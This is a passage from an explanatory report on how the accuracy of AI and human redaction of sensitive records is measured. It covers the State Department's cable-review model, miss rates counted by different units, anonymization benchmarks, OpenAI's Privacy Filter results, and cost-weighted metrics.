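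This supports the department's claim that a conflict can be the reviewer's mistake. It also appears to show that reviewers were about to release cables the policy protected, which is the error they were there to prevent. That makes the 99.5% less reassuring, because if the same reviewers also checked the release pile before anyone corrected them, they would have been too ready to agree that the cables in it were harmless.

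### What the department has reported since

The accuracy figure circulated more widely than the table. Altamirano Rayo told the advisory committee that the model had reached "around 96% agreement" with reviewers, but the only figure near 96% on the slide was the baseline for releasing everything. The department's 2023 report put agreement at 97% to 99%. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, part of a series that Microsoft Federal sponsored, repeated that range without mentioning the 346 conflicts.

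The Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department* credits Stein's pilots with declassifying more than 78,000 cables. That overstates the result, because 78,023 was the size of the whole 1997 test set and the model marked only 48,707 of those cables for release. The Partnership ran the course where Stein developed the idea.

The State Department has extended the system. It began posting 1997 cables online in September 2023, according to its March 2024 FOIA report. By June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables and reduced the number that people had to review by 80%, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The team was also adapting it to other kinds of files, which are less uniform than cables. Stein had warned the committee that a model built for cables would probably start to break down on an email with several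 types of attachment.

The State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) adds that in 2024 the department used machine learning on cables from 1999. Like the June presentation, it describes the programme as a success without giving an error rate. The figures on the 2024 poster appear to be the latest the department has published.

Outsiders have had few other ways to check. In January 2025 a journalist asked the department for its internal audits and safety assessments of the model (Bergin, *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*). The department replied by letter and closed the case. Later that year the historical advisory committee, which the department had regularly briefed on declassification, cancelled its September and December meetings, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025).

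## Should misses be counted by word, document or person?

Error rates for the Epstein files ranged from 0.001% to 91%, largely because Todd Blanche counted all the material while the Wall Street Journal counted women. Developers of redaction tools mostly count words or names, which usually makes the miss rate look low.

### One file, five miss rates

An invented police file contains this passage:

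> Maria Keller reported the theft on 3 May. The clinic moved Keller to another ward in June. Keller appealed, and a colleague has since told police that Keller no longer comes to work.

A document names Keller, who reported a theft, four times. A redaction tool masks the first three mentions and leaves the fourth readable, so its recall by mention is 75%. But anyone who reads to the end learns who reported the theft. Researchers call the person or thing that mentions refer to, here Keller, an entity. The tool exposed the only entity it had to hide, so its recall by entity is zero.

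The file also holds two documents about Keller's supervisor, Tom Brandt. One contains Brandt's name five times and a staff number, the other Brandt's name four times and a telephone number. Each gives the full name once and then only the surname. The tool masks all of this correctly. Leaving the dates aside, and counting entities separately in each document, the file has these miss rates:

| Unit | Total | Missed | Miss rate |
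|---|---|---|---|
| Word or number | 18 | 1 | 5.6% |
| Mention | 15 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Entity | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Document | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The tool made one mistake, and its error rate changes only because the denominator does. A developer improving the tool can learn most from counting by mention, because each mention is a separate chance to fail. An official deciding whether to publish the file needs to know that publication would expose one of the two people in it.

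### When is a name protected?

Hospitals faced this problem early because they share patients' notes with researchers. In *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) proposed "all-or-nothing recall", under which a document scores zero if the tool misses even one of ten mentions of the patient's surname. A rule-based tool they ran on a standard set of hospital records caught 80% of the direct identifiers, but masked all of them in only 19% of the documents.

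The Text Anonymization Benchmark applies the same principle to court judgments. Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, had law students annotate 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The students marked whatever could identify the person they had to protect, and linked different forms of one name, such as "John Howard" and "Mr J. Howard". They also labelled each entity as a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier. The benchmark then has two recall scores:

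- **ER_di** = direct identifiers masked at every occurrence / all direct identifiers
- **ER_qi** = quasi-identifiers masked at every occurrence / all quasi-identifiers

Let T_e be the set of positions where entity e occurs in document d, and M(d) the set of positions that the system masks. The system gets credit for e only if T_e ⊆ M(d), so masking three of four occurrences earns no credit. The numerator and denominator of each fraction sum over all documents and all annotators, so an entity marked by two annotators counts twice.

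Pilán and colleagues work through a short paragraph about an application to the court by a John Doe. Both annotators marked Doe's name and the application number as direct identifiers. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, masked the name but not the number, so its ER_di was (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5. For the quasi-identifiers, one annotator marked Doe's nationality and a date, while the other marked the date, a country and Doe's occupation. Presidio masked the date and the country, so its ER_qi was (1 + 2) / (2 + 3) = 0.6.

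Annotators often disagreed in this way, and the measured amount of disagreement also depends on the unit. Papadopoulou and colleagues report that the annotators' agreement about how to classify the text was 0.46 by passage and 0.79 by character, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The benchmark reports the two scores separately because missing even one direct identifier is a failure. Anyone with the application number can look up the case and find the applicant, even if the tool masked everything else.

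A single recall figure for direct and quasi-identifiers tends to hide missed direct identifiers, because quasi-identifiers are far more common. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, counted 1,612 direct identifiers and 19,197 quasi-identifiers in the benchmark's test set. A tool that caught every quasi-identifier and missed every direct one would have a combined recall of 92%. Presidio's combined recall of 71% on the test set sounds mediocre but usable. Its recall on direct identifiers (ER_di) was 46%, because it missed every application number.

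All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate the danger, as Scaiano and colleagues acknowledge, because a leftover "James" identifies nobody. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, argue that part of a name or a date of birth is usually not enough to identify a patient. They consider the risk very low when researchers can read the notes only inside a secure system. Scaiano and colleagues' full model can also produce a lower risk than ordinary recall suggests. On 120 records from the University of Michigan, their tool missed 2.4% of direct identifiers, but they estimated the average risk of re-identification through such identifiers at 0.7%. The model accounts for invented replacement names, which make a leaked real name hard to spot, and for the chance that nobody tries to identify the patient. Four of the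 Scaiano paper's authors had a financial interest in a company that develops de-identification software.

These are good reasons for hospitals to be less strict with data they keep under control, but they apply much less to a file on a public website. Agencies usually black out names instead of replacing them with invented ones, so a leaked name stands out. Scaiano and colleagues themselves assume that someone will try to identify people when the release is public.

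### From names to people

Entity-level recall can still overstate protection. It scores each document separately, so it would give half credit for the Epstein hotline caller's number, which the department masked in only one of two recordings. It also gives full credit for masking a fact that readers can work out from the surrounding text. The Text Anonymization Benchmark protects only one person per judgment, although judgments also mention witnesses, lawyers and judges.

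*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last two problems with a newer benchmark, SPIA (Subject-level PII Inference Assessment, where PII means personally identifiable information). The benchmark contains 144 of the European court judgments and 531 synthetic online texts. These 675 documents mention 1,712 people, and a reader can learn or infer 7,040 facts about them, such as a name, age, employer or passport number.

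To test a tool, the researchers first let it edit the documents. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then plays the attacker: it reads the edited text, lists the people in it and guesses the facts about each one. The attacker scores 1 for a correct guess, 0.5 for a vaguer one (California instead of Los Angeles) and 0 for a wrong one. If O_i is the number of facts about person i in the original and A_i is the attacker's score for that person, the two protection rates are:

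- **Collective protection rate (CPR)** = 1 − (sum of all A_i) / (sum of all O_i)
- **Individual protection rate (IPR)** = the average of 1 − A_i / O_i over all people

In the researchers' example, a document contains four facts about one person, two about a second and three about a third. The attacker scores 2, 1.5 and 0. The collective rate is 1 − 3.5/9, or 61%. The rates for the three people are 50%, 25% and 100%, which average to an individual rate of 58%. The individual rate is lower because it weights each person equally, so the second person, whom the tool protected worst, counts as much as the others despite having the fewest facts.

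Oh and colleagues tested 19 combinations of tool and language model on 295 of the documents. On the court judgments, a model trained for this kind of text masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers at every occurrence. The attacker still recovered about two thirds of the facts, for a collective protection rate of 33%. The best rate on the judgments was 68%, but the set-up that achieved it paraphrased the text so heavily that it scored lowest for usefulness. Online texts were easier to protect, with a best rate of 87%.

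One tool in the test edits a document repeatedly to protect a single chosen person. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 47% of the facts about the applicants in the judgments, but only 36% of the facts about everyone. Since the second figure includes the applicants, the rate for the other people was even lower. The pattern held for five of the six language models. It reversed on the online texts, perhaps because removing details about an author's family also protects the family.

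A protection rate of 33% does not mean that the attacker identified two thirds of the people. SPIA gives a person's sex the same weight as a passport number, as its creators point out. Some of the facts it counts are also harmless, such as that the president of a section of the court is a judge. The number of people whose name or other direct identifier the attacker recovered would be a better guide to harm, but neither rate provides it. The stronger finding is that a tool can mask almost every direct identifier and still let readers learn a lot about the people concerned.

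*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) uses statements as the unit, rather than names or people. It lists 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from 514 texts and checks which can still be inferred after redaction. This suits company secrets and government policy, where the sensitive information may not be about a particular person.

### How misses compound

A document is free of misses only if the tool catches every sensitive item in it. If the tool catches each item with probability r, and each catch is independent of the others, it catches two items with probability r × r and three with r × r × r. For a document with k items:

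**Probability of no misses = r^k**

The table uses a recall of 98.04%, the figure for OpenAI's redaction model, Privacy Filter. The last column gives the recall a tool would need for 95% of such documents to have no misses.

| Sensitive items in the document | Chance of no misses | Average number of misses | Recall needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 0.06 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 67% | 0.4 | 99.7% |
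| 108 | 12% | 2.1 | 99.95% |

The top and bottom rows match the median number of labelled items per document in two test collections, Ai4Privacy and RedactionBench, as *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports. A developer could test a tool on short snippets, find no misses in 94% of them, and sell it to a court whose long records would nearly all contain at least one. The tool would be just as good at spotting names in the court's records, but each record would contain more names for it to miss.

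The same formula applies to one person's name. At this recall, the tool would have a 92% chance of masking every instance of a name that appears four times, and a 67% chance for one that appears 20 times. The people named most often in a file, such as the complainant or the main witness, are therefore more exposed than someone mentioned once.

### What if the misses are clustered?

Real misses are rarely independent. If a tool doesn't recognise a surname on page 1, it will probably have trouble with the same name on page 5. Scaiano and colleagues checked a similar formula against their hospital records. It predicted that 47% of the documents would leak at least two quasi-identifiers, but only 37% did. They regard the formula as cautious.

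The effect can be much larger. Suppose an agency uses a tool with the same 98.04% recall to redact 1,000 documents, each containing 20 sensitive items. The tool misses 392 of the 20,000 items, but the number of documents affected depends on how the misses are spread across them.

| How the 392 misses fall | Documents with a miss |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same document | 392 |
| Independently | about 327 |
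| All 20 items in each affected document | about 20 |

The same recall could therefore leave anywhere from 61% to 98% of documents clean. The bottom row is best for most of the people in the files, but its 20 or so affected documents would go out with no redactions at all, which might happen if the tool could not read some badly scanned pages. Counting by document gives each of these the same weight as a document with one missed surname.

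Misses can also cluster on particular people, because some names are harder to recognise than others. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. The researchers put the names into short sentences that would make sense with either meaning, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and asked 12 language models to pick out the personal information.

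GPT-5 recognised 97% of common American first names, 72% of ambiguous names and only 12% of names resembling minerals. The sentences were deliberately difficult, and human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a sample of ambiguous names that the models often got wrong. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same family. Still, someone called Adomite has that name in every document, so an agency using such a model would repeatedly put the same person at risk.

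Some of these differences follow ethnic lines. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on 16,000 hospital notes containing 116,160 mentions of names. On average, the tools recognised rare names of white Americans significantly better than popular Asian names. *Behind the Mask* (2022) also found significant disparities in commercial masking tools, especially for names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. When Xiao and colleagues retrained two of the tools they had tested on clinical text with more varied names, overall performance improved and the gaps narrowed.

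An average over a whole collection can hide these people almost completely. Suppose a release names 1,000 people once each, 980 with common names and 20 with names that resemble minerals. GPT-5 would expose about 25 of the 980 and 18 of the 20, based on its recall for each group. Its overall recall would be 95.7%, less than two percentage points below its recall for common names alone.

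## How well do current AI redaction tools perform?

The compounding example used the 98.04% recall of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI released in April 2026. Anyone can download it for free and run it on a laptop, so a hospital or agency can redact its files without sending them to another company. The model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) in a text to one of eight categories, such as private names, addresses, account numbers and passwords, or to none of them. Other software can then mask the text the model flags.

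OpenAI announced an F1 of 96%, with precision of 94.04% and recall of 98.04%, on PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic texts in six languages. The model card, a technical description published with the model (OpenAI, 2026), also includes results from harder tests, many of them much lower.

### What is behind the 96%?

The headline figures count tokens. When OpenAI counted whole passages instead, and gave credit only if the model marked exactly the labelled passage, F1 was 92.6%. The card does not give the matching recall, but its results for the six languages average to the same F1, with an average recall of about 96%. If overall recall was also about 96%, the model missed about 4% of the sensitive passages or got their boundaries wrong, which is twice the miss rate implied by the headline figures. A boundary error can be harmless, such as a stray comma, but it can also leave a surname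 readable.

OpenAI also published a higher score, because it found that many apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. A reasoning model reviewed the unlabeled passages that Privacy Filter had flagged and judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal information. People checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with all of them. Excluding the 10,000 passages raised precision to 96.79% and F1 to 97.43%, but recall hardly moved, from 98.04% to 98.08%. When the reasoning model reviewed labeled passages that Privacy Filter had missed, it agreed with people only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged. This was a cautious correction, but nearly all of the improvement concerns over-redaction. A name that was neither labeled nor flagged by Privacy Filter does not count as a miss in either score.

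Odd labels can also make a test less like real redaction. A later collection from the same producer, Ai4Privacy, labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin (2026) point out this example in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*.

OpenAI tested how much Privacy Filter depends on such clues, using three generated sets of about 1,200 simple English examples. In one set the clue comes before the sensitive item ("This is my home landline number", then the number), in another it comes after, and in the last there is no clue.

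| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

The low recall for phone numbers without a clue is partly excusable, because a bare string of digits could be almost anything. The result for addresses is harder to excuse, since most people can recognise an address without being told what it is. Elsewhere, the card reports a different figure, 95.6% recall, for what appear to be the same English examples with the clue first, and it does not explain the difference.

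Privacy Filter also did poorly on unusual formatting, with recall of 67% when a number's digits were spelled out as words and 63% when extra spaces broke up an item. OpenAI also tested aliases, where, for example, a writer says early on that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Privacy Filter missed the number more often when it was further from the explanation of the alias.

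OpenAI designed these artificial tests to find weaknesses, so users should not expect the same recall on ordinary text, but the results do show where to look for errors. OpenAI lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials among the likely misses, and recommends that medical, legal and government users keep human reviewers. It also says the model does not guarantee anonymity. The eight categories do not include occupation or nationality, for example, so anyone who wants to mask those quasi-identifiers has to retrain the model.

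Users can adjust the balance between misses and over-redactions. OpenAI measured the effect of different settings but does not say in the card which kind of error the default favours. It only warns users to test the default on their own kind of document before relying on it.

### Does the score hold on other text?

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the model with its default settings on 32 collections of text. Six of the English collections contain the kind of personal information a redaction tool should find. A passage counted as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly.

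| Collection | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai4Privacy | 86% | 85% | 0.855 |
| Nemotron (general) | 46% | 70% | 0.559 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 46% | 84% | 0.596 |
| Gretel (financial) | 64% | 49% | 0.554 |
| SPY (medical questions) | 32% | 82% | 0.464 |
| SPY (legal questions) | 31% | 81% | 0.453 |

F1 is again a poor guide to leaks. It is higher on the financial texts than on the medical ones, although the model missed 51% of the sensitive passages in the financial texts and 18% in the medical ones. Precision is low on the medical and legal questions partly because their labels cover only details about the person asking, so a tool that masks the name of that person's doctor is marked wrong. Differing definitions may also explain some of the financial misses, because Uppala found that the model tended to overlook employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which do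 not fit neatly into the model's eight categories.

Even so, recall was between 49% and 85% on all six collections, well below the headline figure. Part of the gap comes from the strict matching rule, but OpenAI's own figures suggest that the rule accounts for only about two points on PII-Masking-300k. Most of the rest is more likely due to unfamiliar text. Nearly all the text in these collections is synthetic, so the results do not show how the model would perform on a real hospital's notes.

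The evidence on other scripts is more mixed. Uppala advises against using Privacy Filter on non-Latin scripts, after F1 fell to 0.04 on Farsi and 0.03 on Ukrainian. But those tests used names from general reference and news text, and OpenAI designed the model to flag only the names of private people. Leaving a head of state's name readable would count as a miss in Uppala's test, even though it is correct behaviour by OpenAI's definition. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, recall was 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian. An agency with files in these languages would have to test the model on them to know which results better reflect how it would perform.

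Two companies report much worse results on real documents. *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) reports recall of 10% on web pages and 38% on health records, and John Snow Labs reports 64% on clinical notes. Both companies sell competing software and chose the texts themselves, so these numbers are little more than a reason for a hospital to test the model on its own records. The gap between 38% and 64% on broadly similar material also suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of notes and labels.

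Steele blames the low recall on a default that OpenAI tuned for precision and says the model card is explicit about this, but the card contains no such statement. Uppala's results also count against this explanation, since recall was higher than precision on four of the six collections in the table and about equal on a fifth. Steele then tried 30 other settings on four short examples. The most aggressive ones found 14 of the 15 sensitive items but flagged about five times as many passages as the default, including the words "our" and "please".

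Retraining looks more promising than changing the settings. When OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of the available SPY examples, recall by token rose from 79.5% to 96.0% and precision from 41.4% to 96.3%. Some of that gain comes from the model learning whose details the SPY labels cover. An agency would need labelled examples from its own records to do the same.

### Longer and messier documents

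RedactionBench, which Brynjólfsson and colleagues published in June 2026, is closer to what an office has to redact. Its 200 documents include tax forms, police reports, discharge summaries and server logs. About half are based on real documents, with invented details filled in. The median document has 108 labelled items, compared with 3 in the Ai4Privacy data.

The labels divide the text into three kinds. Mandatory items, such as passwords, are unsafe to share in any setting. Contextual items, such as the model of someone's car, may or may not need masking, depending on who will read the document. Everything else should stay readable. The benchmark then combines the results into one number:

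**R-Score = mandatory items covered / (number of mandatory items + penalties for contextual items + penalties for over-redaction)**

- A mandatory item adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction. It adds the share of it that the tool masked to the top, so a half-masked password adds 0.5.
- A contextual item has no effect if the tool leaves it alone or masks all of it. If the tool masks only part of it, the share left readable goes on the bottom.
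- A stretch of harmless text that the tool masks adds 1 to the bottom, or 2 if it fills the whole gap between two labelled items.

Suppose a letter has four mandatory items. A tool masks three of them fully and half of the fourth, for a total of 3.5. It also masks three quarters of a contextual item, for a penalty of 0.25, and one harmless word, for a penalty of 1. Its R-Score is 3.5 / (4 + 0.25 + 1), or 0.67.

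Privacy Filter scored 0.58 on the full benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, a large general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored highest of the 35 model entries, with 0.71. The researchers gave it and the other large models tools for editing files, because this worked better than asking them what to redact. These were leading models in the spring of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Privacy Filter's F1 of 96% and R-Score of 58% are different measures, so the difference between them can't be read as a drop in accuracy. An R-Score is lower than an F1 even when the errors are the same. If a tool always masks whole items, and we ignore contextual items and the double penalty for full gaps, the R-Score is TP / (TP + FN + FP), which equals F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 of 0.96 then becomes an R-Score of 0.92. The rest of the difference comes from harder documents, different rules about what to mask, and the benchmark's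 averaging of scores over documents.

The R-Score also shares F1's most serious weakness for redaction. It can rank a tool that leaks a password above one that only masks too much. A tool that misses the password but catches the other three mandatory items, with no other mistakes, scores 3/4, or 0.75, while a tool that catches all four but also masks two harmless words scores 4/6, or 0.67.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of document. Privacy Filter scored 0.78 on legal documents, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.72, but only 0.23 on computer logs, where Claude scored 0.44. There were only 18 legal documents, so the order could easily change with a different selection. Still, a court need not assume it has to send its files to the largest model available. Both models were also unreliable from one document to the next. Privacy Filter scored 0.31 or less on a fifth of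 all the documents, and Claude scored 0.45 or less on a fifth.

### What can readers still work out?

RedacBench and RAT-Bench measure how much a reader can learn from redacted text. They are useful for assessing quasi-identifiers and indirect clues, which a model like Privacy Filter mostly leaves in place. Neither benchmark includes Privacy Filter, and both used language models that are now at least a generation old.

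RedacBench, from Jeon and colleagues, gives the redaction tool a security policy along with each text. Its 187 policies range from a rule that instructors' names are confidential to a ban on sharing anything about business strategy. The benchmark measures security as the share of sensitive statements that a reader can no longer infer after redaction, and utility as the share of harmless statements that a reader can still infer.

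| Model and method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking words and phrases | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rewriting once | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5, rewriting once | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, rewriting twice | 80.9% | 37.6% |

With ten of the eleven models tested, masking left more than half of the sensitive information available to a careful reader. Rewriting the text removed more of it, but even the most secure set-up left in 19% of what the policies protected, and it destroyed 62% of the harmless information.

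Rewriting can also introduce unsupported statements, which is a drawback for official records. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the texts, 3.36% of the statements in its versions had no basis in the original, sometimes because it had replaced a real name with an invented one. That may be acceptable in research data, but a court can hardly publish a judgment that contains facts the judge did not write.

The benchmark uses another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge what a reader could infer. Jeon and colleagues checked this judge on all 8,053 statements. It missed 1.45% of them when given the full text, and still reported finding 2.62% after the researchers had removed the evidence. If those rates held throughout, the true security score behind the 80.9% would be about 83%, a small correction. But the 1.45% comes from complete texts, where inference is easier. A stronger model, or a person who knows the people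 involved, might piece together fragments in a redacted text that GPT-4.1-mini could not. The judge may also be biased in the other direction, because many of the texts come from famous email archives and it may have memorised the redacted words.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked the more practical question of whether an attacker could tell who the text was about. They took 100 profiles from US census survey data, invented matching names, addresses and phone numbers, and had GPT-4.1 write texts such as medical appointment transcripts. Each text had to convey five quasi-identifiers, and most versions also contained a direct identifier. After a tool redacted the text, GPT-4.1 played the attacker. A person counted as re-identified if the attacker recovered a direct identifier, or enough quasi-identifiers to have more than a one-in-five chance of picking out the right person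 from the US population.

| People re-identified | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio (Microsoft) | 41% | 77% | 30% |

In the GPT-4.1 row, the model used a redaction prompt that Anthropic published. "Unusual form" covers slang, odd formatting and partly masked details. With standard forms, the tools usually caught the direct identifier, and the attacker succeeded mainly by combining quasi-identifiers. With unusual forms, many of the tools that look for set types of name and number also missed direct identifiers. OpenAI's tests of spelled-out digits and odd spacing had similar results. This matters for emails and transcripts, where people do not write phone numbers in a standard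 way.

The attacker identified only 32% of people from implied details without any redaction, compared with 28% in the last column, so the tools made almost no difference. With one tool the rate was 37%, higher than with no redaction, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance in a test of 100 profiles. Azure had low rates, but it also removed a lot of harmless text.

These percentages do not predict how many people in an ordinary file would be identifiable, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose profiles rare enough to be easy to identify. The test is better for comparing tools than for estimating the risk of a release, but it does suggest how to reduce that risk. One method in the test has a language model attack its own redacted text and then revise it. Given a list of the details to protect, this method cut re-identification to 2% for standard forms and 18% for unusual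 ones. With a generic list of categories from Presidio, the rates were 56% and 84%. An agency that knows which facts would identify its witnesses can therefore protect them much better by listing those facts for the model than by asking it to remove personal information in general.

### Are people any better?

An agency that rejects an AI tool because it misses names may return the work to a tired employee who also misses them. Brynjólfsson and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison of people and AI models. They asked 85 people in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree to redact excerpts of up to 25 lines, then compared the results with the models' on 48 documents.

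| | Mean R-Score on 48 documents |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 |
| People | 0.77 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.64 |

The best models did slightly better than the participants, and Privacy Filter did clearly worse. The researchers calculated the human score by pooling the participants' answers and using the most common decision for each character. This probably makes the score higher than a typical individual's, since one person's slip disappears if the others caught the item. The participants were not trained redactors, though, and had only a short tutorial on the software.

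The scores also do not show whether people or models would leak less. According to Brynjólfsson and colleagues, people lost points mainly because they redacted imprecisely and masked more than they needed to. The models' lead could therefore come largely from fewer over-redactions, which would not protect someone whose name a model had missed.

Human participants masked 89.4% of the mandatory items, leaving roughly one in ten readable. Many of the excerpts started with some redactions already in place, which may have helped them. Privacy Filter's headline miss rate is only 2%, but that figure comes from very different texts, so it does not show that the tool is safer than people. On RedactionBench itself, Privacy Filter scored lower than the human participants.

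Participants differed most over the contextual items. On average they masked 47.7% of them, but some masked nearly all and others hardly any. This reflects disagreement about privacy more than carelessness. A better model or a more alert reviewer would not remove that disagreement, so someone has to set the policy in advance.

People paid to spend half an hour on unfamiliar documents don't represent a hospital's records staff or a court clerk well. Trained staff may well miss less, but State Department reviewers have misread the department's guidance, which suggests that training doesn't guarantee accuracy. To compare a tool with its staff fairly, a hospital or court could plant known items in a set of its own records, give the same set to the tool and to staff at their normal workload, and count how many items each leaves readable.

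Most agencies will probably have an employee check what the tool suggests. In the RedactionBench study, participants who began with better redactions on the page tended to finish with better ones. The correlation was weak (0.16), but it suggests that reviewers do not fully correct a poor draft. If the tool and the reviewer each miss 10% of names, together they will miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. But a reviewer may also miss a rare surname that the tool does not recognise, particularly when everything else on the page is already masked.

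## How can unequal costs be built into a metric?

A metric can count misses more heavily than over-redactions only if someone decides how many times worse a miss is. An agency can then use that ratio to compare redaction tools and to decide which items to mask and which to send to a reviewer.

### Expected cost

The most direct way to use the ratio is to multiply each kind of error by its cost and add the results:

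**Expected cost = (misses × C_miss + over-redactions × C_over) / all items**

Here C_miss is the cost of one miss and C_over the cost of one over-redaction, in any unit. The cost ratio is C_miss / C_over. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends expected cost over accuracy, which is the special case where the two costs are equal. Speech researchers use expected cost routinely, but Ferrer found few other fields that do. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, including one devoted to fairness and accountability.

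Systems A and B have the same accuracy on the invented collection of 100,000 items. A misses 10 of the 1,000 sensitive items and over-redacts 490 harmless ones, while B misses 490 sensitive items and over-redacts 10 harmless ones. The table gives each system's total cost, counting one over-redaction as one unit.

| Cost ratio | System A | System B | Mask nothing | Mask everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
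| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| 10 | 590 | 4,910 | 10,000 | 99,000 |
| 100 | 1,490 | 49,010 | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,490 | 490,010 | 1,000,000 | 99,000 |

A does less harm than B at any ratio above 1. Ferrer suggests dividing the harm a system does by that of the less harmful fixed policy, here either masking everything or masking nothing. A result above 1 means the system does more harm than that policy. At a ratio of 1,000, masking everything is the less harmful policy, and A scores 0.11 while B scores 4.9. An agency would therefore do better to withhold the whole collection than to use B.

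### When should a system mask an item?

Suppose an item has probability p of being sensitive. Leaving it readable has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and masking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over. Masking is cheaper when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_over, which rearranges to:

**Mask if p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)**

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this rule for any choice between two classes. For instance, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Multiplying both costs by the same number does not change the threshold, so only their ratio matters.

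| Cost ratio | Mask if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

At a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, a system should mask an item even when the chance that it is harmless is 99.8%. An agency doesn't have to apply that ratio to everything. Elkan points out that costs can differ from case to case. For example, a bank's loss from a fraudulent payment depends on the amount. A redaction tool could likewise mask witnesses' names when the probability that they are sensitive exceeds 0.001, but use a threshold of 0.1 for office telephone numbers.

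The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in a thousand items scored 0.001 is sensitive. Many classifiers rank items well but give scores too close to 0 or 1. An item with a true probability of 2% might then score 0.0001 and stay readable. Elkan's remedy is to use labelled data to find the score that corresponds to the operator's chosen probability threshold.

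When a model underestimates risk, the threshold with the lowest cost is likely to be lower than the one the rule gives. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's estimates implied. If missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as operating too aggressively on a benign one, the rule puts the threshold at 10%. For these women, a threshold of 6% gave the lowest cost.

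A model's probabilities also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer trains a model on text in which half the items are sensitive, and an agency runs it on files in which 1% are. If nothing else differs, an item that the model scores at 0.5 has only a 1% chance of being sensitive. Elkan's correction then puts the right threshold for a ratio of 1,000 to 1 at about 0.09 on the model's own scale, so an agency that entered 0.001 would mask far too much.

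### F-beta, fixed recall and net benefit

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β:

**F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)**

Setting β to 1 gives F1. In F2, the usual choice for favouring recall, a miss counts four times as much as an over-redaction. Counting a miss 1,000 times as much would require a β of about 32.

Ferrer shows that when two tools do equal harm, F-beta, unlike expected cost, gives a higher score to the one that flags more items. Suppose two tools each process a file with 1,000 sensitive items. One misses 100 of them and over-redacts nothing, while the other misses none and over-redacts 400 harmless items. If a miss is four times as harmful as an over-redaction, the tools do equal harm, but F2 is 0.918 for the first and 0.926 for the second. Of the 32 measures Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, only F1 failed both of their tests. A model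 with the correct probabilities does not necessarily get the best F1 score, and F1 mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly accounting for costs.

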